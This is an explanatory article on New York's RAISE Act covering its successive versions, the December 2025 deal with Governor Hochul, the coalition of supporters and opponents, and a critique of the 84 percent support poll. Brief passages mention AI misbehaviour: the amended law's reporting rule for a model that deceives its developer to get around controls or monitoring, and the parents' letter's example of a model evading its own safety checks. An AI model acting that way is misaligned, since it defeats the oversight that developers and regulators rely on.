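# Supporters of New York's RAISE Act: researchers, advocacy groups and polling

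## The bill and the versions that people supported

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Two Democrats sponsored it, Andrew Gounardes in the State Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It affects only companies that can afford to train the largest models. *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the companies likely to be affected.

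A company that builds such a model has to write and publish a plan for keeping it from contributing to a disaster, and tell the state quickly when something goes badly wrong. The bill that passed in June 2025 called such a disaster "critical harm" and defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

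Many people have backed the RAISE Act, but their support is hard to add up because the name has covered quite different texts. The bill that people endorsed in April 2025 required outside audits, a requirement that was gone by August. People who praise the law today are supporting a version without the ban on releasing a dangerous model, which was arguably the boldest provision in the bill that the legislature passed.

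### Three texts under one name

All three versions concern "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The number of operations, or arithmetic steps, used in training is a rough measure of a model's size and power. The first two versions also included a criterion based on the cost of the computing.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | The June text | The amended law |
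|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $100 million in total training compute cost | The same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violation | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
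| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |

Bores introduced the Assembly bill on March 5, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453*, and Gounardes filed the Senate version on March 27. The first printing of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was the strictest of the three versions on nearly every point. Large developers had to hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted files, and publish the resulting report with limited redactions. They could not punish employees, contractors or unpaid advisers for telling the attorney general about a serious danger. A company that set out to train a model large enough to be covered by the law needed a safety plan before training began, while the June text required one only before the company used or released the model.

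The first version of the bill, from March, capped fines at a share of the developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent after that. The June version instead had the flat caps that people usually quote, $10 million and $30 million. The two versions give the same caps for a developer that had spent $200 million, and the flat caps are lower for any developer that had spent more. A developer with $1 billion in training costs would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text and $10 million under the June one.

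The New York State Senate's June 3 printing of the bill introduced the flat caps and still had the audits and the whistleblower section. Neither of those provisions appeared six days later in what became the final printing of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). MultiState counted them as two of the bill's four key requirements. Developers had complained that audits would be costly and might not work. Bores's office believed that existing New York labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Within days of the change, however, California's working group on frontier AI published a final report that recommended third-party audits.

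Some less prominent edits also narrowed developers' responsibility. Under the March text, a developer could be held responsible for harm inflicted by a person if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct be a foreseeable result of those activities, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

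Both houses passed this text on June 12, 2025, three days after its printing. The Senate vote was 58 to 1. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* lists 78 votes in favor and one against across two Senate votes that day, and 20 of the 78 came from a unanimous Rules Committee vote. The Assembly followed within hours, according to the dated list of actions at Open States, a public database of state bills. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were among the co-sponsors. Support in the Senate was very broad, but it was for the slimmed-down bill, and a June vote in Albany is often not final.

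### What happens to a New York bill after it passes

New York governors have an unusual amount of say over bills that the legislature has already approved. The tool is the "chapter amendment", and MultiState set out how it works:

1. The two houses pass a bill but do not send it to the governor straight away. By long custom they wait until the governor asks for it, which for a controversial bill can mean late December.
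2. Once the bill arrives, the governor has a short time to sign or veto it. For the RAISE Act this was ten days, not counting Sundays.
3. The governor tells the sponsor and the legislative leaders what changes would earn a signature. These can be technical fixes or can gut the bill.
4. If they reach a deal, the governor signs the original bill, word for word as the legislature passed it.
5. The leaders then introduce a second bill containing the changes, and the legislature passes that too.

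No law requires the legislature to carry out the last step, but no legislature has yet failed to do so. MultiState also reported that Hochul had used the device more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

This is why supporters spent the second half of 2025 trying to persuade one person. After June 12 there was no committee left to lobby and no floor vote to win, and Hochul could decide whether there would be a law and also, to a large extent, what would be in it. Her opponents in this fight knew that as well as the bill's friends did, and the industry spent heavily against it. Bores, who was by then running for Congress, held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's own campaign, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. (Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.)

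Asking Hochul to sign the RAISE Act was a different request from asking her to sign it without changes. She could grant the first and refuse the second, which is roughly what she did. The date and exact request of each letter from researchers and parents therefore matter about as much as who signed it.

### The December negotiation

The bill reached Hochul on December 9, almost six months after it passed. That day, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, she sent back a draft that replaced the bill's entire text with the nearly unchanged wording of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had adopted in September.

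SB 53 is a transparency law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't forbid them to release anything. According to Lapowsky, copying it would remove New York's release ban and its rules for "distilled" models, smaller models that a company trains on the output of a larger one. The sponsors had included those rules with China's DeepSeek in mind. Companies with powerful models but little revenue would escape the main duties, and fines would be capped at $1 million. Lapowsky's anonymous sources seem to have favored the sponsors' side, so the background details they supplied warrant some caution. Her account of the changes is solid, though, because reporters for City & State obtained the draft itself, and their account in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* matches hers.

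One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. There is a decent argument for that view. The big developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so a New York copy would have changed little for them, apart from giving a second attorney general the power to punish violations.

Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, made the case for copying California by telling City & State that matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard while Congress did nothing. Hochul's own reasons are less clear. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) wrote in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that she gave no public explanation, and guessed that she saw SB 53 as less likely to provoke the industry. However, she did give a reason in her signing memorandum, where she wrote that the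 bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The objection that the release ban was vague has some merit. The ban depended on the term "unreasonable risk", which the June text never defined, so a developer could not have known in advance exactly what was prohibited. But courts apply reasonableness standards all the time, and if vagueness was the problem, a definition would have fixed it without removing the ban.

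The sponsors had always described California's law, SB 53, as a minimum standard. Gounardes compared their own bill to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini". Legislative leaders would not accept an exact copy of SB 53 either, Route Fifty reported, and for some days a veto looked likely. Hochul signed the bill on December 19 after reaching a deal with Gounardes and Bores. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the result as a rewrite based on California's law, with a few changes to strengthen it.

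The sponsors listed those changes in the New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost them $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will enforce the law, write rules and publish a yearly report.

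### How much of the June text survived?

The amended law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but greatly narrowed what a developer must report. Under the June text, a developer had 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it, if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, counts such a theft as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception to this requirement of actual harm concerns deception. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

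A weaker rule replaced the release ban. Large developers must comply with their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek fines if they don't. So if a company has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test, releasing one anyway would break the law. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

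The June text set its threshold at $100 million in spending on computing, while the final law uses $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that trains a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold must still publish some basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can fine only large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could therefore train a model as powerful as anyone's and have few obligations under the law. The June text would have covered such a laboratory fully because of its spending on computing.

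Other changes made the bill stricter. The catastrophe threshold is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the June text. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must regularly send the new office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from that use. The office can also consider further reporting and publication requirements. Phillips-Robins and Singer single out this rule-making power as a real difference from California's SB 53, which relies on existing agencies. They also note that SB 53 adds protections for whistleblowers inside AI companies while the RAISE Act does not, probably because New York's general whistleblower law may already apply.

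Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes Bores as saying that the deal had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation. Route Fifty's headline called it watered down. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the deal with. New York's law is modestly stronger than SB 53 but a good deal weaker than the bill that 58 senators voted for, and it is much closer to Hochul's opening offer than to the sponsors' text.

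### Where the law stands now

The bill Hochul signed in December 2025 was formally still the June text. Lawmakers introduced a second bill with the agreed changes just before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul signed that bill on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. It repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article.

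The version that the legislature originally passed in June was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, which by a literal count was March 19. On paper, it was therefore in force for about a week before its repeal.

The amended law applies from January 1, 2027. The new office's first annual report, which will include any changes it recommends to the law, is due in 2028. In October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stricter follow-up bill, the "RAISE Act 2.0". Congress could still override the law. Phillips-Robins and Singer judged in February 2026 that this was the most likely way for it to be overturned, since the Trump administration could probably do little to block it without Congress.

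## Researchers and organisations that backed the bill

In July 2025, a month after the bill passed, nearly 40 AI experts signed a letter supporting it. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models. Both received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

By July, the current version of the bill was the June text, from which the sponsors had removed the annual audits. Anyone who supported the bill that month because of the audits was mistaken about what it contained, and at least one organization was still making that mistake in November.

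The campaign's most famous supporters were researchers. In a November press release, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns against the big technology companies, listed Hinton and Bengio as supporters of the bill, along with itself and the youth-led advocacy group Encode.

### What the researchers were qualified to judge

A researcher who endorsed the RAISE Act was saying that AI might soon help to cause a disaster, and also that this particular statute would make one less likely. On the danger, Hinton and Bengio are about as well placed as anyone. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, quoted for its warning about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. (This also means that the report and the letter are not fully independent evidence,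 since Bengio led one and signed the other.)

Experts disagree about how severe AI's harms could be. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had spent years dismissing the more extreme fears, and a list of 40 names doesn't show how many other researchers would have refused to sign. For the risk of biological weapons, Gounardes also cited evidence that doesn't depend on the signatories' reputations. He quoted OpenAI's own finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

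Whether the statute would work depends in large part on legal questions, where a Turing Award winner's expertise is not much help. A supporter's blog post from December 2025, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, took about 20 hours to research and write, and its author still wasn't sure that the law would apply to anyone. The June text covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. It was unclear whether a New Yorker using ChatGPT would be enough for the law to apply, and whether a court would see that as New York regulating interstate commerce. The author guessed that the law would survive a challenge but stressed that this was a layman's guess.

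AI researchers can judge two parts of the design: whether the amount of computing used in training identifies the right models to regulate, and how much a developer's own safety tests are worth. The loss of the audits matters most for the second, because the June text left the state relying largely on developers' own test results. The letter is therefore good evidence that the risk was serious enough to justify a law, but weaker evidence that this law would reduce it.

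### The open-source objection

People who build AI also opposed the bill. The AI Alliance (2025), a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open-source AI, wrote to the legislative leaders on June 10, two days before the vote. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, an earlier letter from opponents published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had criticized the annual audits, which the sponsors then dropped. The AI Alliance objected to provisions that remained in the bill.

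In its letter, the AI Alliance called the number of operations used in training "a bad proxy for actual risk". Training methods keep improving, so developers can build equally powerful models with less computing, and the Alliance noted that smaller models were already competing with the largest. This is correct, and it means that a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models over time. But it is an odd reason to reject the bill, because the obvious remedy is to cover more models, which the Alliance would presumably have liked even less. The June text already did this to a small extent through its rules for distilled models.

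The threshold is also practical because a company can work out its computing bill before it starts training, but can't know how dangerous a model is until it has tested it. A law that applied only to dangerous models would make every startup run expensive tests just to find out whether the law applied. The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, wanted to avoid this, and argued in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* that putting the duties on the biggest companies would let smaller ones keep competing.

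The complaint about open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to answer. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix problems and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The AI Alliance argued that it was therefore "infeasible" for open developers to anticipate and prevent malicious uses, and that the bill would be "a de facto ban" on large open models in New York.

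That is probably true for some models. If a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the June text would have made it very hard to publish the weights, and most supporters would say that was the bill's purpose. A developer could still have released an open model without such abilities, along with a safety plan. The letter didn't name any existing open model that would have failed the test. It made a better point about uncertainty: because the bill never defined "unreasonable risk", a cautious legal department might have held back a model that the law would have allowed.

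Other parts of the letter overstated the case. It said that developers would be liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent", but the June text covered other people's misuse only where better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The letter seems to refer to this test elsewhere, when it criticized the bill for relying on "untested concepts" such as whether developers could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses. It also warned that startups would lose access to the open models they depend on. That could happen if developers stopped releasing them, but startups would not have taken on a large developer's duties just by using an open model. The December blog post noted that those duties passed to someone else only with full ownership of the model's intellectual property.

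The sponsors had a more general reply to claims that companies couldn't comply. In August, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had volunteered to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. This is a reasonable answer for companies that sell access to closed models. It is a weaker answer to the AI Alliance, because Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open models in America, had refused to sign the code.

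### Why the organizations joined

Few of the organizations behind the bill had the same reasons as the researchers, though Encode came closest. It had co-sponsored an earlier and stricter California bill on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. During 2025 it was also fighting a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. Encode praised a letter in which 260 state lawmakers opposed that moratorium, citing concerns that included children's safety online, scams aimed at the elderly and risks to patients. For Encode, then, a New York law would address catastrophic risk and also show that states could still act.

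The technology watchdogs cared most about corporate power. When the Senate passed the bill, Accountable Tech (2025) said the bill would hold "Big Tech" to standards that other industries already meet, such as publishing safety reports and planning for disasters. Nicole Gill, the group's executive director, said it would put New Yorkers' safety ahead of company profits. The Tech Oversight Project made a similar argument and treated the industry's spending against Bores as a point in the bill's favor. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are remote, such as AI helping someone build a weapon, could still want the largest companies to publish their plans and report their failures.

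The Public Employees Federation, a union of 54,000 professional, scientific and technical workers, gave the bill more local credibility. Its president, Wayne Spence, wrote a newspaper article with Bores in November arguing that preventing catastrophic harm is part of a public employee's duty. The union had a more direct interest in a different AI bill, on automated decisions by state agencies, local governments and public universities, which Public Employees Federation (2025) had asked Hochul to sign in July. New York State AFL-CIO's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) says that this other bill would prevent layoffs when governments adopt AI. The RAISE Act has no such provision. The AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, lists both bills but doesn't say that it campaigned for the RAISE Act, so it would be a stretch to count the whole labor movement as a supporter.

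Dance/NYC, which represents dance workers in New York City, was perhaps the least expected ally. *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) told members on November 13 that dancers need protection from the "theft and replacement" of their creative work, but the RAISE Act addresses neither. Dance/NYC partly acknowledged this by describing the bill as groundwork for stronger protections later, which is a sensible political reason to support it. But it also told members that the bill protected whistleblowers and required third-party audits, although both provisions had been removed five months earlier. Members who relied on the alert when they wrote to Hochul were therefore asking for something close to the March draft.

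The groups also worked together, so the length of the list overstates how many of them judged the bill independently. Dance/NYC and the December blog post directed readers to the same campaign website to write to the governor. According to the blog post, the campaign group Eko bought a full-page ad, and the anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P. held events in early December. ThePetitionSite's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* asked for signatures and cited a figure of 84 percent public support.

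On November 17, several organizations supported the bill in a joint letter. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a co-signer, later quoted the letter's main argument, that the bill would establish "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media first appeared. The signatories blamed that failure for more than a decade of harm to young people. This is a fairly persuasive argument for acting early, but it fits the RAISE Act less well, because the harm usually attributed to social media is spread thinly across millions of children, while the Act deals with disasters. For example, a 2005 law to stop social networks from causing 100 deaths through a weapon or an autonomous crime would have done very little about teenage depression.

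The coalition also said that New York could set "a new national standard". Because SB 53 was already law in California, this could only mean a stricter standard, which Hochul's draft of December 9 did not offer.

### The parents' letter

Three days after that draft, more than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul. The Tech Oversight Project organized the letter with ParentsTogether, a national parents' group. Some signatories had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Most signed with a first name and an initial. They came from places as far apart as Brooklyn, Buffalo and Potsdam, near the Canadian border.

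The parents were clearer than most supporters about which version of the bill they wanted. In their letter, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published in full, they asked Hochul to sign it "as passed by the New York State Legislature". Field (2025), in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, also reported that they wanted no changes. Two days later the *Buffalo News* published an article by two students, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, who wanted AI companies to be held accountable in the way students are. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025) presented the letter and the article as part of a push against weakening the bill, but in the passage it quoted, the students asked only for Hochul to sign.

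The parents' letter said the bill's release ban would require a company that found a "catastrophic failure mode" to hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. The letter gave three examples: a model that encourages self-harm in minors, one that helps produce bioweapons, and one that evades its own safety checks. The bioweapons example plainly fits the June text. Evading safety checks could also fit if it created a serious enough risk of disaster.

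The self-harm example almost certainly falls outside the ban, which concerned only critical harm. A chatbot that drove even twenty children to suicide would fall far short of the threshold of 100 casualties. But the June text didn't say that all the casualties had to come from one event, and a popular chatbot talks to millions of children, so the total could conceivably reach 100.

Even then, the harm had to come about in one of the ways the bill listed. These cases involve no weapon, which leaves only the bill's provision on crimes by a model acting alone. Intentionally helping someone to attempt suicide is a crime in New York, so a determined lawyer could argue that the provision applies. But the lawyer would have to show that a conversation with a teenager involved no meaningful human intervention, and that the model's behavior matched a crime that depends on intent. The company would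 also have had to foresee all of this, on a scale of 100 casualties, before releasing the model. The argument would fail under SB 53, which counts only harm from a single incident.

The bill's opponents were closer to the truth on this point. *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, a leaflet from American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the law would have "little impact on the safety of kids or consumers". That is roughly right about the chatbot conversations that had brought many of these parents into the campaign, but it is too sweeping, since children would benefit as much as anyone from a prevented pandemic. The Tech Oversight Project had also wrongly linked the bill to chatbot harms in its November press release naming Hinton and Bengio. The release said the bill would make companies plan for harms including chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives", although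 it also gave the bill's threshold of 100 deaths.

Parts of the parents' letter also undercut its request. The parents wrote that the bill and SB 53 both relied on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates". If the two worked the same way, there was little reason to object to Hochul's draft. The main reason to object was the release ban, which was a prescriptive mandate. The parents also praised the bill for creating no new bureaucracy, but the amended law set up a new state office.

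The parents wanted the state to stop AI companies from releasing products that the companies knew to be dangerous. The June text contained a similar rule for much larger dangers, but the parents did not get the rule they wanted. The Tech Oversight Project had urged Hochul not to weaken the bill. Five days later, it nonetheless called the signing a "key victory" and credited parents with getting the bill's protections into law.

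### The AI companies came last

Some accounts list OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the RAISE Act, including Global Relay's *NY passes landmark AI law to ensure safety of advanced models*, published in December. But the two companies expressed that support at the signing, for the December deal, so it isn't evidence that they supported the June text.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told *The New York Times* that the company still preferred a single federal standard, but that New York joining California was "a big step in the right direction". A month earlier, a super PAC called Leading the Future was already funding the industry's campaign against Bores. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the super PAC personally, not as a matter of company policy. The super PAC had called an earlier version of the bill a "clear example" of state laws that would slow American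 progress and help China. The bill's sponsors had also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in July on the growing danger of AI-made biological threats. His warning supported their case for regulation, but he was not endorsing their bill.

Anthropic had been more ambivalent than hostile. Co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the company had no official position on the bill, but he worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had designed it to exclude small companies. Anthropic's support in December was a change of position, but the bill had also changed by then.

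Some of the bill's critics softened their opposition for the same reason. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step", and American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, but still complained that startups would face different rules in every state.

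## What the 84 percent poll shows

The campaign's figure for public support of the RAISE Act, 84 percent of New Yorkers, comes from one survey by the polling firm Beacon Research. The firm's head, Matthew Shelter, announced the results on the political news site Empire Report on June 9, 2025, three days before the legislature voted.

According to Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, Beacon conducted 1,002 online interviews with registered New York voters between May 15 and May 20. Support was 84 percent and opposition 8 percent, which leaves 8 percent with no view. The stated credibility interval was plus or minus 3.5 points. (Pollsters calculate such an interval from a statistical model when they haven't drawn their sample at random.)

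Support was high in every group that Shelter listed:

- By party, it was 87 percent among Democrats, 82 percent among Republicans and 71 percent among unaffiliated voters.
- By region, it was 87 percent in New York City, 82 percent in the suburbs and 83 percent upstate.
- By race, it was 97 percent among Black voters, 90 percent among white voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters.

Sixty percent of respondents thought the bill would make families safer, and 9 percent thought it wouldn't. Sixty-four percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill, and 4 percent said they would be less likely.

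The article is labeled "sponsored content" but doesn't name a sponsor. It doesn't include the question wording or full tables, and Beacon doesn't seem to have published them elsewhere. Shelter had also worked for years for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee, and the article told legislators that the bill "pays political dividends". None of this makes the numbers wrong, since campaigns need accurate polling too, but clients tend to publish the polls that help them and withhold the others.

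### What were voters supporting?

Beacon's poll is decent evidence that voters liked the bill's goal when a pollster described it, but weak evidence that they already knew about the bill, that they approved of its exact terms, or that it would affect their vote.

Most respondents very likely did not know the bill. That same week, Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) found that 58 percent of registered voters had no opinion of Antonio Delgado, the state's lieutenant governor. If most voters had no opinion of the state's second-highest official, it can't be that 92 percent had a settled view of a pending bill on frontier models. Respondents must have been reacting largely to what Beacon told them.

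That was probably similar to the summary in Shelter's article, which says companies would have to test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks, "like disruptions to our power grid or automated criminal activity", before release. If the tests found serious threats, the companies would need reasonable safeguards or would answer to the attorney general. A proposal described this way is hard to dislike. In the same May survey, Siena Research Institute found 82 percent support for making subscriptions easy to cancel and 81 percent for free school meals, so a figure in the eighties is not suspicious in itself. Support is often that high when a measure has an obvious benefit and no drawback is mentioned.

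The summary leaves out the fines, the release ban and the yearly outside audits, all of which were in the bill when Beacon did its interviews. The sponsors dropped the audits the day the article came out. A summary this short would have fitted Hochul's version nearly as well as the June text, so the poll gave supporters a good argument against a veto but hardly any argument against her changes.

The petition on ThePetitionSite is more careful with the figure than Shelter's headline. It repeats the article's description of the bill almost word for word, but applies the 84 percent figure only to the bill's "goals".

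The claim about votes is the weakest. A question about a single issue encourages people to say that it matters, because no other issue competes for their attention. In a national poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

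New Yorkers don't seem very different. In June 2026, Siena Research Institute (2026) asked registered voters to choose their most important issue from a list of six or to name another. Cost of living came first with 53 percent. AI was not on the list, and only 1 percent named an issue of their own. A list discourages people from volunteering their own answers, so this result understates the interest in AI. For a nervous legislator, the more useful number in Beacon's poll was the 4 percent who would hold support for the bill against a candidate.

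### Do the figures add up?

A poll's overall result is the average of its groups' results, weighted by group size, so Beacon's published figures should be consistent with one another. Beacon didn't publish its group sizes, but Marist Poll (2025) gives the makeup of New York's registered voters in a survey from that April. The following calculation combines Beacon's results with Marist's group sizes, and neither pollster produced it.

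| Group | Share of registered voters | Reported support | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 90% | 54.0 |
| Black | 13% | 97% | 12.6 |
| Latino | 15% | 79% | 11.9 |
| Everyone else | 12% | Not published | 5.5 needed to reach 84 |

For 12 percent of voters to add only 5.5 points, their support would have to be about 46 percent, which is 25 points below the lowest figure Shelter reported for any group. Siena Research Institute (2025) described a May sample that was 67 percent white, 15 percent Black and 11 percent Latino. With those shares, support among the remaining voters would have to be about 7 percent, which is not believable.

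Several things could have gone wrong:

- **Rounding.** If every published figure was rounded in the most helpful direction, support among the rest rises from 46 to about 54 percent. This helps, but not enough.
- **Small groups.** "Everyone else" would be about 120 people in Beacon's sample, and a result for so few could easily be off by nine points. Emerson College Polling's *Governor Race 2026* gives the standard warning that demographic subgroups have wider credibility intervals than the full sample. Chance could have produced an unusually low figure, but probably not one this low.
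- **Different weighting.** Beacon may have had fewer white voters than Marist, or counted some people as both white and Hispanic. Fewer white voters can't be the whole explanation. For the rest to match Hispanic voters' 79 percent, with the Black share unchanged, white voters would have to be only about 24 percent of the sample.
- **A misprint.** If white support was really 83 percent, support among everyone else comes to a sensible 81 percent.

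A misprint is perhaps the simplest explanation, though this is a guess without Beacon's tables. Upstate is the whitest part of New York, and support there was 83 percent, which is hard to reconcile with 90 percent among white voters statewide.

The regional figures, weighted by Marist's shares, give 84.2 percent, which matches the headline figure. The party figures give about 82 percent, but that gap would close if Beacon's sample had fewer unaffiliated voters than Marist's, for instance because Beacon counted people who lean toward a party as members of it. The problem is therefore probably in the racial breakdown and not in the headline figure, and the racial breakdown is not reliable enough to quote without seeing the tables.

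Beacon also asked about Hochul's performance, and found that 54 percent approved and 41 percent disapproved. The article's headline said her approval "surges". Siena Research Institute, which finished its interviews the day Beacon began, found 50 percent approval and 46 percent disapproval. Siena's April figures were 48 and 45 percent, and it described the change as little movement. Both pollsters found 70 percent approval among Democrats.

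The four-point gap in the governor's approval between the Beacon and Siena polls is within their combined uncertainty. Beacon's sample may still have been slightly more favorable to the governor than Siena's, and perhaps also to a bill sponsored by Democrats. A tilt of that size would barely change a 76-point lead.

### How much the wording matters

A bigger worry is the missing question. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, shows how far wording can move the result, because groups on both sides polled it in 2024:

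- The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included arguments from supporters and opponents, and found 59 percent in favor and 20 percent against.
- The *California Likely Voter Survey* described the proposal and found 77 percent in favor.
- A Chamber of Commerce poll told people that "burdensome regulations" like SB 1047 might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. It found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against.

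Support for one bill thus ranged from 28 to 77 percent. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the Chamber's question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring", The American Prospect reported. His complaint was fair, but a very favorable description can be just as misleading.

After critics objected to earlier polls on SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters still supported the bill. This is the most convincing of the SB 1047 polls because Ball's help with the questions makes it much harder to blame the result on their wording.

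The answer choices also matter. In June 2026, Siena Research Institute asked whether a one-year halt to new permits for large data centers, which the legislature had just passed, would be good or bad for New York, and recorded "in the middle" as a possible answer. Forty-six percent said good, 21 percent said bad, and 33 percent were in the middle or unsure. Beacon's 8 percent without a view looks low by comparison, even though a halt on data centers is a more divisive idea than safety testing.

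Sponsorship is a smaller problem when the pollster is open about it. Anthropic, which had an obvious stake in the subject, paid for a survey of 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts in June and July 2026. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026) names Anthropic as the sponsor and gives the method and margin of error. The group also published its detailed tables.

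GBH (2026) reported that three-quarters of those voters favored the rules then before the state senate. The rules included safety frameworks for major developers and a commission to consider matters such as outside audits. A skeptical reader can look up what Anthropic paid for and discount the result accordingly, but Beacon's readers don't know who paid or what the question was.

### What newer polls found

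Later surveys help fill the gap, though none repeats Beacon's question. The closest match is the AI Policy Institute's national survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026.

The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral pollster. Its *New Polling* (2026) says the institute educates the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organization that does advocacy. But it publishes its questions in full, so readers can judge them.

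One question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) is close to Shelter's summary of the RAISE Act. It described a bill in Congress that would make companies run safety tests on the most powerful AI systems before releasing them. It included supporters' argument that the bill would prevent large-scale harm and opponents' argument that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Of the respondents, 71 percent supported the bill, 13 percent opposed it and 16 percent were unsure.

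Support was 72 percent among both Democrats and Republicans, which backs up Shelter's claim that the issue crosses party lines. New York's Democratic lean therefore can't easily explain why Beacon's figure was 13 points higher. If Beacon left out the opponents' argument, that could explain much of the difference. A fair guess is that around seven in ten New York voters would support a bill like this after hearing the case against it.

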